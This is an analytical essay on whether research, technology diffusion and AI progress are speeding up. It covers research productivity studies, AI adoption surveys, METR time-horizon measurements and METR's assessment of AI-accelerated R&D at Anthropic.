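This is reassuring only if research effort can keep growing. With β at 3.4 and λ at 1, research effort growing 1% a year could sustain TFP growth of only about 0.3% a year. Countries have expanded research partly by moving a larger share of their workers into it, which cannot go on forever, and population growth is slowing. AI systems that can do research would remove these limits, at least while companies could keep adding computers.

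### More patents, but not more growth

Bloom and colleagues infer trends in ideas from trends in growth, without counting the ideas themselves. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separate the step from research to patents from the step from patents to growth. They linked patents to nearly all private non-farm employers in the United States, using data from 1977 to 2021.

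Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. A firm that spent 10% more on R&D typically obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and almost 5% more by the mid-2010s. Among listed companies alone, patents per dollar fell, which may help explain why earlier studies found a decline. Fort and colleagues adjusted R&D for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues adjusted it for wages. Using wages would probably make the improvement look larger, since skilled wages have tended to rise faster than prices.

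The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. In 1977–1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. In 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth common to all these firms, after accounting for their patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its starting level.

Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, for instance because large companies have become better at keeping rivals from using theirs. Another possible explanation is that the study counts only sales from firms' American sites, and American firms have moved much of their manufacturing abroad. The results do not show which is right.

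Patents may not measure ideas well. Firms keep some inventions secret and patent others mainly to block competitors. A patent may protect a minor change to a bottle cap or the basis of a new industry. Fort and colleagues therefore also counted citations from other firms' patents, as well as "breakthrough" patents, whose wording is unlike that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Per dollar of R&D, both measures were higher at the end of the study period than at the start, though breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, then dropped before partly recovering.

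If firms had simply been patenting more trivial inventions, patents should have become less closely tied to growth, and they did not. This defence is reasonable, but the link is only a correlation. A firm that expects its sales to grow has more reason to patent, so the link could strengthen without patents contributing more to growth.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If patents measure ideas and λ is 1, the number of new patents per unit of research is δ × A^(1−β), which rises as the stock of ideas, A, grows whenever β is below 1. Patents per dollar could therefore increase even while a given percentage gain in the stock of ideas takes more and more research. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates imply that more research produces more patents, but not necessarily that the number of patents grows at a faster rate.

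Most of the fall in research productivity also came before most of the period that Fort and colleagues studied. In the figures of Bloom and colleagues, productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, but it fell by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) used census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that additional R&D raised total factor productivity by more than it used to, which is evidence against ideas getting harder to find. By contrast, Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the evidence of Bloom and colleagues together with related studies, and broadly agrees that improvements keep taking more research.

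The disagreement matters for how much AI could raise growth. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy is more researchers, which AI could supply. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI might produce many new ideas without much effect on growth, because the obstacle is how ideas spread between firms. The group has a stake in this debate because one of Fort's co-authors, Nathan Goldschlag, works there.

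### The dispute over disruptive science

Citation patterns provide another kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on growth. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a citation-based measure called the CD index.

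The index rests on the idea that a disruptive paper makes earlier work less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on. For each paper, it sorts publications from the following five years into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and N is the number that cite only its references. The score is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + N)

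The score runs from −1 to 1. If six later publications cite the paper but none of its references, two cite both, and twelve cite its references but not the paper, the score is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2.

If a paper has no references, B and N are both zero, so a single citation gives it the highest possible score. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the original analysis included about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the charting software had left them out of the published charts of scores, but they were still included in the averages. Most top-scoring patents had no recorded references, and the same was true of papers in a second database. When Holst's team looked up random samples of 100 papers and 100 patents without recorded references, they found that 93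 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

Missing references can create an apparent decline in disruptiveness because record-keeping has improved. Suppose that 10% of papers from 1950 wrongly score 1 because their references are missing, and that the others average zero, so the overall average is 0.1. If better records cut the share of errors to 2% by 2000, the average falls to 0.02. Disruptiveness then seems to have dropped by 80% even though science has not changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the top-scoring entries, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

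*Nature* published their critique on 12 August 2026, almost three years after they submitted it, together with a reply from Park's team. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, reports that the team used the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model in the reply and still found a decline. The team described the decline as equal to the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) made a similar case in an earlier draft.

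Much of the argument is about databases. Park's team used Web of Science, which is not freely available, and the critics relied partly on an open alternative called SciSciNet. Park's team say that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample are editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other non-research items, which often legitimately have no references. The critics' own figures make this plausible, since about 22% of the SciSciNet papers had a score of 1, compared with 4% in Web of Science.

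But when the critics removed top-scoring papers from Web of Science, the decline almost disappeared there too. They lacked the information to remove only papers without references, so they had to remove every paper that scored 1, including any that deserved that score. Funk told The Economist, in *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, that the critics had reconstructed the original data improperly.

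Both sides could be right if bad records caused most of the decline originally reported but a real decline remains. The published critique claims only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline, a milder claim than the title of the 2024 draft. VUB, Holst's university in Brussels, quotes his colleague Vincent Ginis as saying that the correction does not show science becoming more groundbreaking.

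Longer reference lists cause a separate problem. If a paper cites more earlier work, more later publications will cite one of its references without citing the paper itself, which raises N and moves the score towards zero. Alexander Petersen and colleagues make this argument in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). The Economist reports that, after correcting for longer reference lists, they found that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

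Even a real decline in average disruptiveness would reveal little about research productivity. Park's team say that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a growing literature. If scientists publish ten times as many papers and make the same number of breakthroughs, average disruptiveness falls while progress continues at the same rate. That leaves the question of why ten times as many papers did not bring more breakthroughs, which the measurements of Bloom and colleagues address more directly.

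### Proofs that a computer can check

AI could change how much research a discovery takes. Suppose a mathematician working with an AI model proves a conjecture that generations of researchers had attempted. If only people count as research effort, research productivity has risen enormously. But Bloom and colleagues count all research spending, including equipment, so computing would count too. The proof could then be the result of a great deal of cheap computing applied to a problem that was as hard as ever. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how much computing went into the proof and into failed attempts at other problems.

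Mathematics also has an advantage over most research because mathematicians and AI models can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Since checking takes so little effort, a model can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail, and mathematicians can trust a proof that none of them has read in full. AI has made papers so much easier to write that STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, has limited how many each author may submit.

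Few of the technologies that Bloom and colleagues studied allow such quick checks. A plant breeder has to wait for the crop to grow, and researchers who want to know whether a cancer treatment improves five-year survival have to wait five years. AI could still make these experiments more productive by choosing better candidates. If it doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, the same number of trials would yield twice as many treatments, but each trial would take as long as before.

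A proof of a famous conjecture may also have little economic effect at first, because mathematicians have often worked out the conjecture's consequences beforehand. The methods behind the proof may be worth more than the theorem, especially in fields such as software, where a computer can test much of the work automatically. It is less clear whether AI research is such a field. A program can score a new training method, but often only after an expensive experiment, and a method that scores well may not work as well in a larger model.

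## How quickly new technologies spread

A new idea affects the economy only once people use it, so the speed of change depends on how quickly technologies spread as well as how quickly researchers find them. Technologies now reach most countries much sooner after their invention than they did a century ago. There is far less evidence that people then start using them heavily any sooner.

### The S-curve

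In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers switched to hybrid corn, which gave higher yields but meant buying new seed every year. In each state, the share of corn land under hybrid seed followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), give the usual formula:

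share = c / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, c is the ceiling, a sets when the curve starts to climb, and b sets how steeply it climbs. The share grows fastest at half the ceiling. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, which is 4.4 years if b is 1 and 22 years if b is 0.2.

Iowa's farmers switched to hybrid corn within a few years in the 1930s, while Alabama's started much later. Griliches attributed the delay to seed companies, which had to breed separate hybrids for each region and began with the most profitable markets.

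Economists have two main explanations for the S shape. One is that people learn from existing users that the technology works, so adoption speeds up as users multiply and slows down as non-users run out. The other is that people differ in how much they would gain. As the price falls, the few with the most to gain buy first, then the large group in the middle, then the few with the least to gain. Both explanations predict much the same curve, so the shape alone doesn't show why a technology is spreading or how much a price cut would help.

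### Late arrival and light use

An S-curve of adopters doesn't measure how much each of them uses the technology. A household that makes one telephone call a month counts the same as a busy office. Fink and colleagues note that a technology's growth usually no longer follows an S-curve once researchers account for how much it is used.

In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found a way to separate a technology's adoption lag from its intensity of use. The adoption lag is the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, and the intensity of use is how much the country uses it after that. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) describe the growth of telephone lines as following nearly the same curve in every country, except that the curve starts later in some and lies lower in others.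 A later start reflects a longer adoption lag, and a lower curve reflects less intensive use.

Late adoption and low use are hard to tell apart at any single date, but growth rates help distinguish them because use grows fast just after a technology arrives and more slowly later. Suppose that in 1950 two countries each had half as many telephone lines as the United States, relative to the size of their economies. The number of lines was growing by 15% a year in one country and by 3%, about the American rate, in the other. The first country probably got telephones late and was catching up, while the second probably got them early and used them less. The method allows for income, so a low intensity of use does not just mean that poor countries buy less of everything.

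Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how long new technologies took to arrive, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. In Comin and Mestieri's model, these trends alone would have widened the income gap between Western and other countries 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000. The gap actually widened 3.9-fold, so light use of technology may have greatly reduced incomes even in countries that technology had already reached.

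### Two centuries of adoption lags

Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars. The table gives some of their estimates. Intensity is an average across countries, with advanced economies set to 100%.

| Technology | Counted from | Average adoption lag | Average intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 years | 66% |
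| Telephones | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

According to their summary, adoption lags fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. The 15-year figure does not match their estimates, since the only post-2000 technologies in the sample are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. It is closer to the average for all technologies since 1950, about 17 years.

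Adoption lags have fallen a great deal. Across the whole sample, the lag was about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology appeared, so it halved roughly every 60 years. For technologies from after 1990, the lag shrank by 5.7% per year. This later figure is weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears, because it rests on three successive generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), and a phone company that already has masts and customers can upgrade more easily than it could start from nothing.

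The recent lags are also short for reasons unrelated to how fast technologies spread. Fink and colleagues count solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954, decades before it was cheap enough for most buyers, but they count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway. Their data end in 2023, so no country could have a 4G lag of more than 14 years, and countries still waiting for it are left out of the average. They also discarded 43% of their estimates because they were too imprecise or placed a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

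Adoption lags have still fallen over the long run when compared more fairly. Electricity took an average of 49 years to arrive from the opening of Thomas Edison's first public power stations in 1882. 2G took eight years from its commercial launch in Finland in 1991, and the data covered enough years to show a lag of up to 32. But solar power and electric cars, with lags of 56 and 37 years, show that a technology can still take decades to spread if it is expensive at first.

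Intensity of use has not improved in the same way. Fink and colleagues put the average intensity in developing economies at 53% of that in advanced ones, while one of their regressions gives 44%. Among technologies from before 1990, the gap was wider for the more recent ones.

Developing economies seem to have caught up with advanced economies in mobile networks, and may even have overtaken them. However, the data on 2G, 3G and 4G count everyone who lives within range of a network, including people who don't own a phone. On average, developing economies still use mobile phones, computers and the internet only about half as intensively as advanced economies. The network data therefore show that signals now reach nearly everyone, but they don't measure how much people use them.

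### Years to 50 million users

Charts of how long each technology took to reach 50 million users are much better known than any of this research. A widely copied version lists 38 years for radio, 13 for television and four for the internet. Newer versions add apps that took months or days.

Much of the pattern comes from the choice of starting dates. Radio's 38 years only makes sense if the count starts with laboratory experiments in the 1890s, long before public broadcasting. The internet's four years are counted from the 1990s, when it opened to ordinary customers. The internet took more than 25 years if the count starts in 1969, when the first computers on its predecessor, ARPANET, were connected.

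Fifty million people is also a smaller share of the world's population now (about 0.6%) than in 1900 (about 3%), so a modern product can reach that many users even though more than 99% of people don't use it.

Prices and infrastructure matter even more. An early telephone customer paid a substantial subscription, and the company had to run a wire to the building. Someone who tries a new free app already has a phone, a connection and often an account with the same company. The app can spread quickly because these earlier technologies are already in place, so a fair measure of its adoption time would include some of the decades spent building mobile networks.

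These charts also leave out failures such as Google+, a social network that attracted tens of millions of users within months of its launch in 2011. Google closed it to consumers in 2019. Signing up takes a minute, so the number of sign-ups doesn't show whether people come to depend on a technology or just try it once.

### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask a representative sample of people whether they use a technology. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports that 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, 21 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The internet took about five years to reach a similar share of people, and personal computers took about twelve.

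This comparison also depends on starting dates. The St. Louis Fed counts from the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. With the dates that Fink and colleagues use, computers would have taken about 20 years and the internet 17. AI would have taken four years if counted from 2020, when OpenAI first offered outside developers its GPT-3 language model. AI is still the fastest even if only its own date is moved back, so the result is fairly solid. But AI needed no new device and had a free version from the start, so its speed in this comparison too partly reflects the earlier spread of computers and the internet.

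*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who run the survey, gives a revised August 2024 figure of 44.6%. By the second quarter of 2026, adoption had reached 61.8%. Use grew from almost nothing to about 45% in the first 21 months after ChatGPT's release, but by only 17 points in the next 21. This slowdown would be expected on an S-curve, as fewer people are left to adopt the technology.

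Generative AI also spread between countries unusually fast. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70% of global generative AI traffic at launch, but only about 25% a month later. For many countries, an adoption lag that once lasted decades had shrunk to weeks, although traffic shares do not measure how much each person used the technology.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals, and their adoption is harder to track because the Census Bureau has changed its survey question twice. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which added uses such as marketing and drafting emails, and the share jumped to about 18%. If the two series are joined, adoption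 appears to almost double within weeks only because the wording changed.

Under the broader question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of U.S. firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Bureau's national figures, gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025, 19.8% for mid-April 2026 and 24.6% for early October. The share grew by 14% over the first five months and by 24% over the slightly longer period that followed. Adoption therefore seems to have accelerated during 2026, although the series covers less than a year.

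The Census Bureau's survey question changed again on 19 October 2026. An executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The share of businesses reporting AI use barely moved, reaching 25.0% at the start of November. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share who don't know whether they use AI has risen to 13.9%, but no one has shown that the new name caused the increase.

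Firms have predicted their own adoption quite well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption had reached that level by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). Just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and Kent Applied put actual use at 21.7% in late June. A sudden jump in adoption would probably show up in these plans some months ahead.

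Other surveys produce very different figures because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, but about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) notes that a survey by the Atlanta Fed gave 78%. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a large bank equally. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by number of employees, so a bank's whole staff counts if its executive reports any use at all. Most American employers are small, and small firms use AI less. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it in October 2026, by Willison's calculation from the Bureau's data.

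### How much they use it

All these surveys measure how many people or firms use AI at all. To measure how widely workers use it across their tasks, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which of those they regularly used AI for. Only 2.8% of tasks had AI use above 50% among the workers who did them. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and the rate was zero for collecting samples from patients and for driving a truck.

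In about 40% of occupations, more than half of workers used AI for some part of their job, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). More than 80% of computer programmers used it. But even in these occupations, workers used AI for different parts of the job, and no single task had switched almost completely to AI. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

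Use within firms is similarly narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed, which included marketing, finance and customer service.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

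A technology's total use is the number of users multiplied by the average use per user. The table shows an example for a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees who each work 40 hours a week.

| Situation | Employees who use AI | Hours per user per week | Total hours with AI | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 2 | 400 | 1% |
| Adoption doubles | 400 | 2 | 800 | 2% |
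| Adoption doubles, but each newcomer uses AI for one hour | 400 | 1.5 | 600 | 1.5% |
| Everyone adopts | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Adoption doubles and use deepens | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 10% |

In a company of 1,000 employees who work 40 hours a week, suppose those who adopt AI use it for an average of two hours a week. When adoption doubles from 20% to 40%, AI is still used in only 2% of the company's working hours. Total use will not have doubled if the keenest employees adopted first, because later adopters use AI less. If the whole staff used AI for two hours a week, the share would reach 5%, and any further growth would have to come from employees using it for longer. If 400 employees used AI for ten hours a week each, the share would be 10%.

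Real figures for the United States resemble the second row more than the last. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they went from using AI in about 15% of their working hours to about 16%. Roughly three quarters of the growth in total use therefore came from new users.

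The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, while Bick and colleagues describe weekly hours per user at work as flat since November 2024. The difference is small, and the survey is too imprecise to show which is right. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that people report their daily use in broad bands, such as one to four hours, and that the published figure is the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals their answers allow.

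The share of time AI saves on the work it is used for has not grown much either. In mid-2026, workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of all working hours. They used it in 6.3% of hours, so the same work would have taken 8.5% without it, and AI saved about a quarter of that time. The same calculation for the start of the period gives 28%, even though AI models improved enormously in between. One likely reason the share did not grow is that many people kept using better models for the same emails and searches. People are bad at estimating time they did not spend, so these estimates are suggestive at best.

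Hours may be the wrong measure if the way people use AI changes. Someone who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent, which then works alone for five hours, would report ten minutes of use. Surveys also miss AI that people don't notice, such as suggestions built into an email program, which is why Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound. Depth of use could be growing faster than the surveys show, particularly in software, where agents can do much of the work.

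There are also reasons to expect existing users to use AI more. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, perhaps because they learned to use it on one task and then tried it on others. It could also be that keener users started earlier, but people whose jobs made them likely to use AI at work were also more likely to use it at home, which fits the learning explanation better. If learning is the main obstacle, use will grow as people gain experience. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors will take longer to overcome. Only about 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, compared with the 61% predicted from one measure of AI's abilities.

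New technologies now reach users faster than they used to. Adoption lags have shortened over two centuries, and generative AI reached a large share of Americans sooner than computers or the internet did. There is no comparable evidence that use deepens faster after adoption. The gap between countries in how intensively they use technologies has persisted even as lags shortened, and the hours each user spends with AI at work have hardly risen since late 2024. But the gap between countries doesn't directly measure how quickly use deepens within a country, and less than two years of data on AI can't show whether its use is deepening more slowly than computer use did in the 1980s.

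## Whether AI progress itself is speeding up

AI models are improving faster than they used to, even if people may be slow to find new uses for them. On tasks whose results a computer can check, progress is roughly twice as fast as it was a few years ago. There is much less evidence of a speed-up in work that takes judgement, which includes a good deal of AI research.

### How METR measures time horizons

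An ordinary benchmark can't reveal acceleration for long, because no model can score above 100%. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had more or less reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Later models could hardly improve on that score, however much better they were.

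METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, a scale that has no maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

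Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested 13 models on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks ranged from picking the right file out of a list, which takes a few seconds, to projects that take many hours. Skilled people attempted most of them first, so that the researchers knew how long each one took. For each model they then fitted a curve that can be written as

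chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is about a fifth of the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, which makes s roughly 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 64% of half-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

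These tasks are tidier than most real work, since each is self-contained and a program scores the result. The task lengths are also based on how long the work took people who, like new employees, didn't know the project. When METR tried the method on problems in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If the same range applies, a task rated at eight hours might take someone who knows the code well between half an hour and an hour and a half.

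### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though perhaps faster in 2024. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

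| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 6.1 months | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | 4.4 months | 6.5-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues | as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

This is acceleration in the strict sense, since the growth rate itself has risen. As a rough check, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have reached only about seven hours.

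However, the two endpoints come from different tests, because METR added much longer tasks in between. Before the November update, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had to estimate how long the others take. In its notes on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction. The doubling time since March 2025 would be 5.3 months if the true figure were 13.5 hours rather than 27, and 3.5 months if it were 54 hours. The 27-hour figure would have to be almost four times too high to fit the old seven-month doubling time.

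*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also found the trend more robust than the individual horizons. Its pseudonymous author allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, including attempts in which they failed. Systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, those tasks are longer than their recorded times suggest, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

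A subtler problem is that equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those which take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier increase in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years may have been easier to achieve than the growth since then, which makes the recent speed-up more impressive.

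### Epoch's index

Time horizons come from one organisation's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Each benchmark is informative only about models near its own difficulty. Because models and benchmarks overlap, the calculation can still place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale, even if they have few tests in common.

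Acceleration here means gaining more points per year on the index, because percentage growth is meaningless on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that progress, measured this way, had been almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before "reasoning" models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change. But the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have improved models in these fields through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is easiest when a computer can check the answers.

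Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that AI ability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same amount of change. Lewis is right that this rules out any claim about *the* speed of AI progress. But the measurements are still meaningful, because a forecaster can ask whether a particular index has departed from its earlier trend.

### METR inside Anthropic

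Public models lag behind the ones companies have in-house, so METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it free access to their models.

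METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The earlier period began at almost the same time as the speed-up that Epoch AI found, so the new pace seems to be a second acceleration.

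The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change. But METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives reinforcement learning as an example of something that simply made progress easier, and treats whether the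 speed-up will sustain itself as a separate question.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to describe what was missing, and it had little reason to invent a result. But METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the figure deserves less confidence than the finding that progress has sped up.

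Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's findings show the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expects from future models. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that the company's models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

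### A jump or a steeper slope?

A series can rise unusually fast for a year without any lasting change of pace. To separate the two, one can fit

index = a + bt + j + c(t − T)

where t is time, T is the date of the suspected change, and the last two terms apply only after T. The slope before T is b. A one-off jump shows up as j, and a lasting change of pace as c. If c is zero, the series has moved up but carries on at its old speed.

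Suppose an index that gains 15 points a year makes a one-time jump of 7.5 points, half a year's progress, and then continues at its old rate. Counting the jump, it gains 22.5 points over the next year, 1.5 times its usual rate, but averages only 17.5 points a year over three years. One year of data can therefore easily make a one-time jump look like acceleration. The test also finds a change too easily if researchers choose the date T after looking at the data, because they will tend to pick the date that makes the change look largest.

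Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, a larger model, without any change in slope, but he argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the same data and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. This reading seems sensible, and it would make the lasting acceleration smaller than METR's headline figure but still substantial. There are too few models to determine exactly how much of the improvement came from the jump and how much from the steeper slope.

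Very large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology. AI Impacts searched several dozen trends, including the size of ships and the power of explosives, and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress, at the previous rate, in one jump. These included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The search probably exaggerates how often such jumps happen, because the group chose many of the trends after people suggested them as examples of sudden change.

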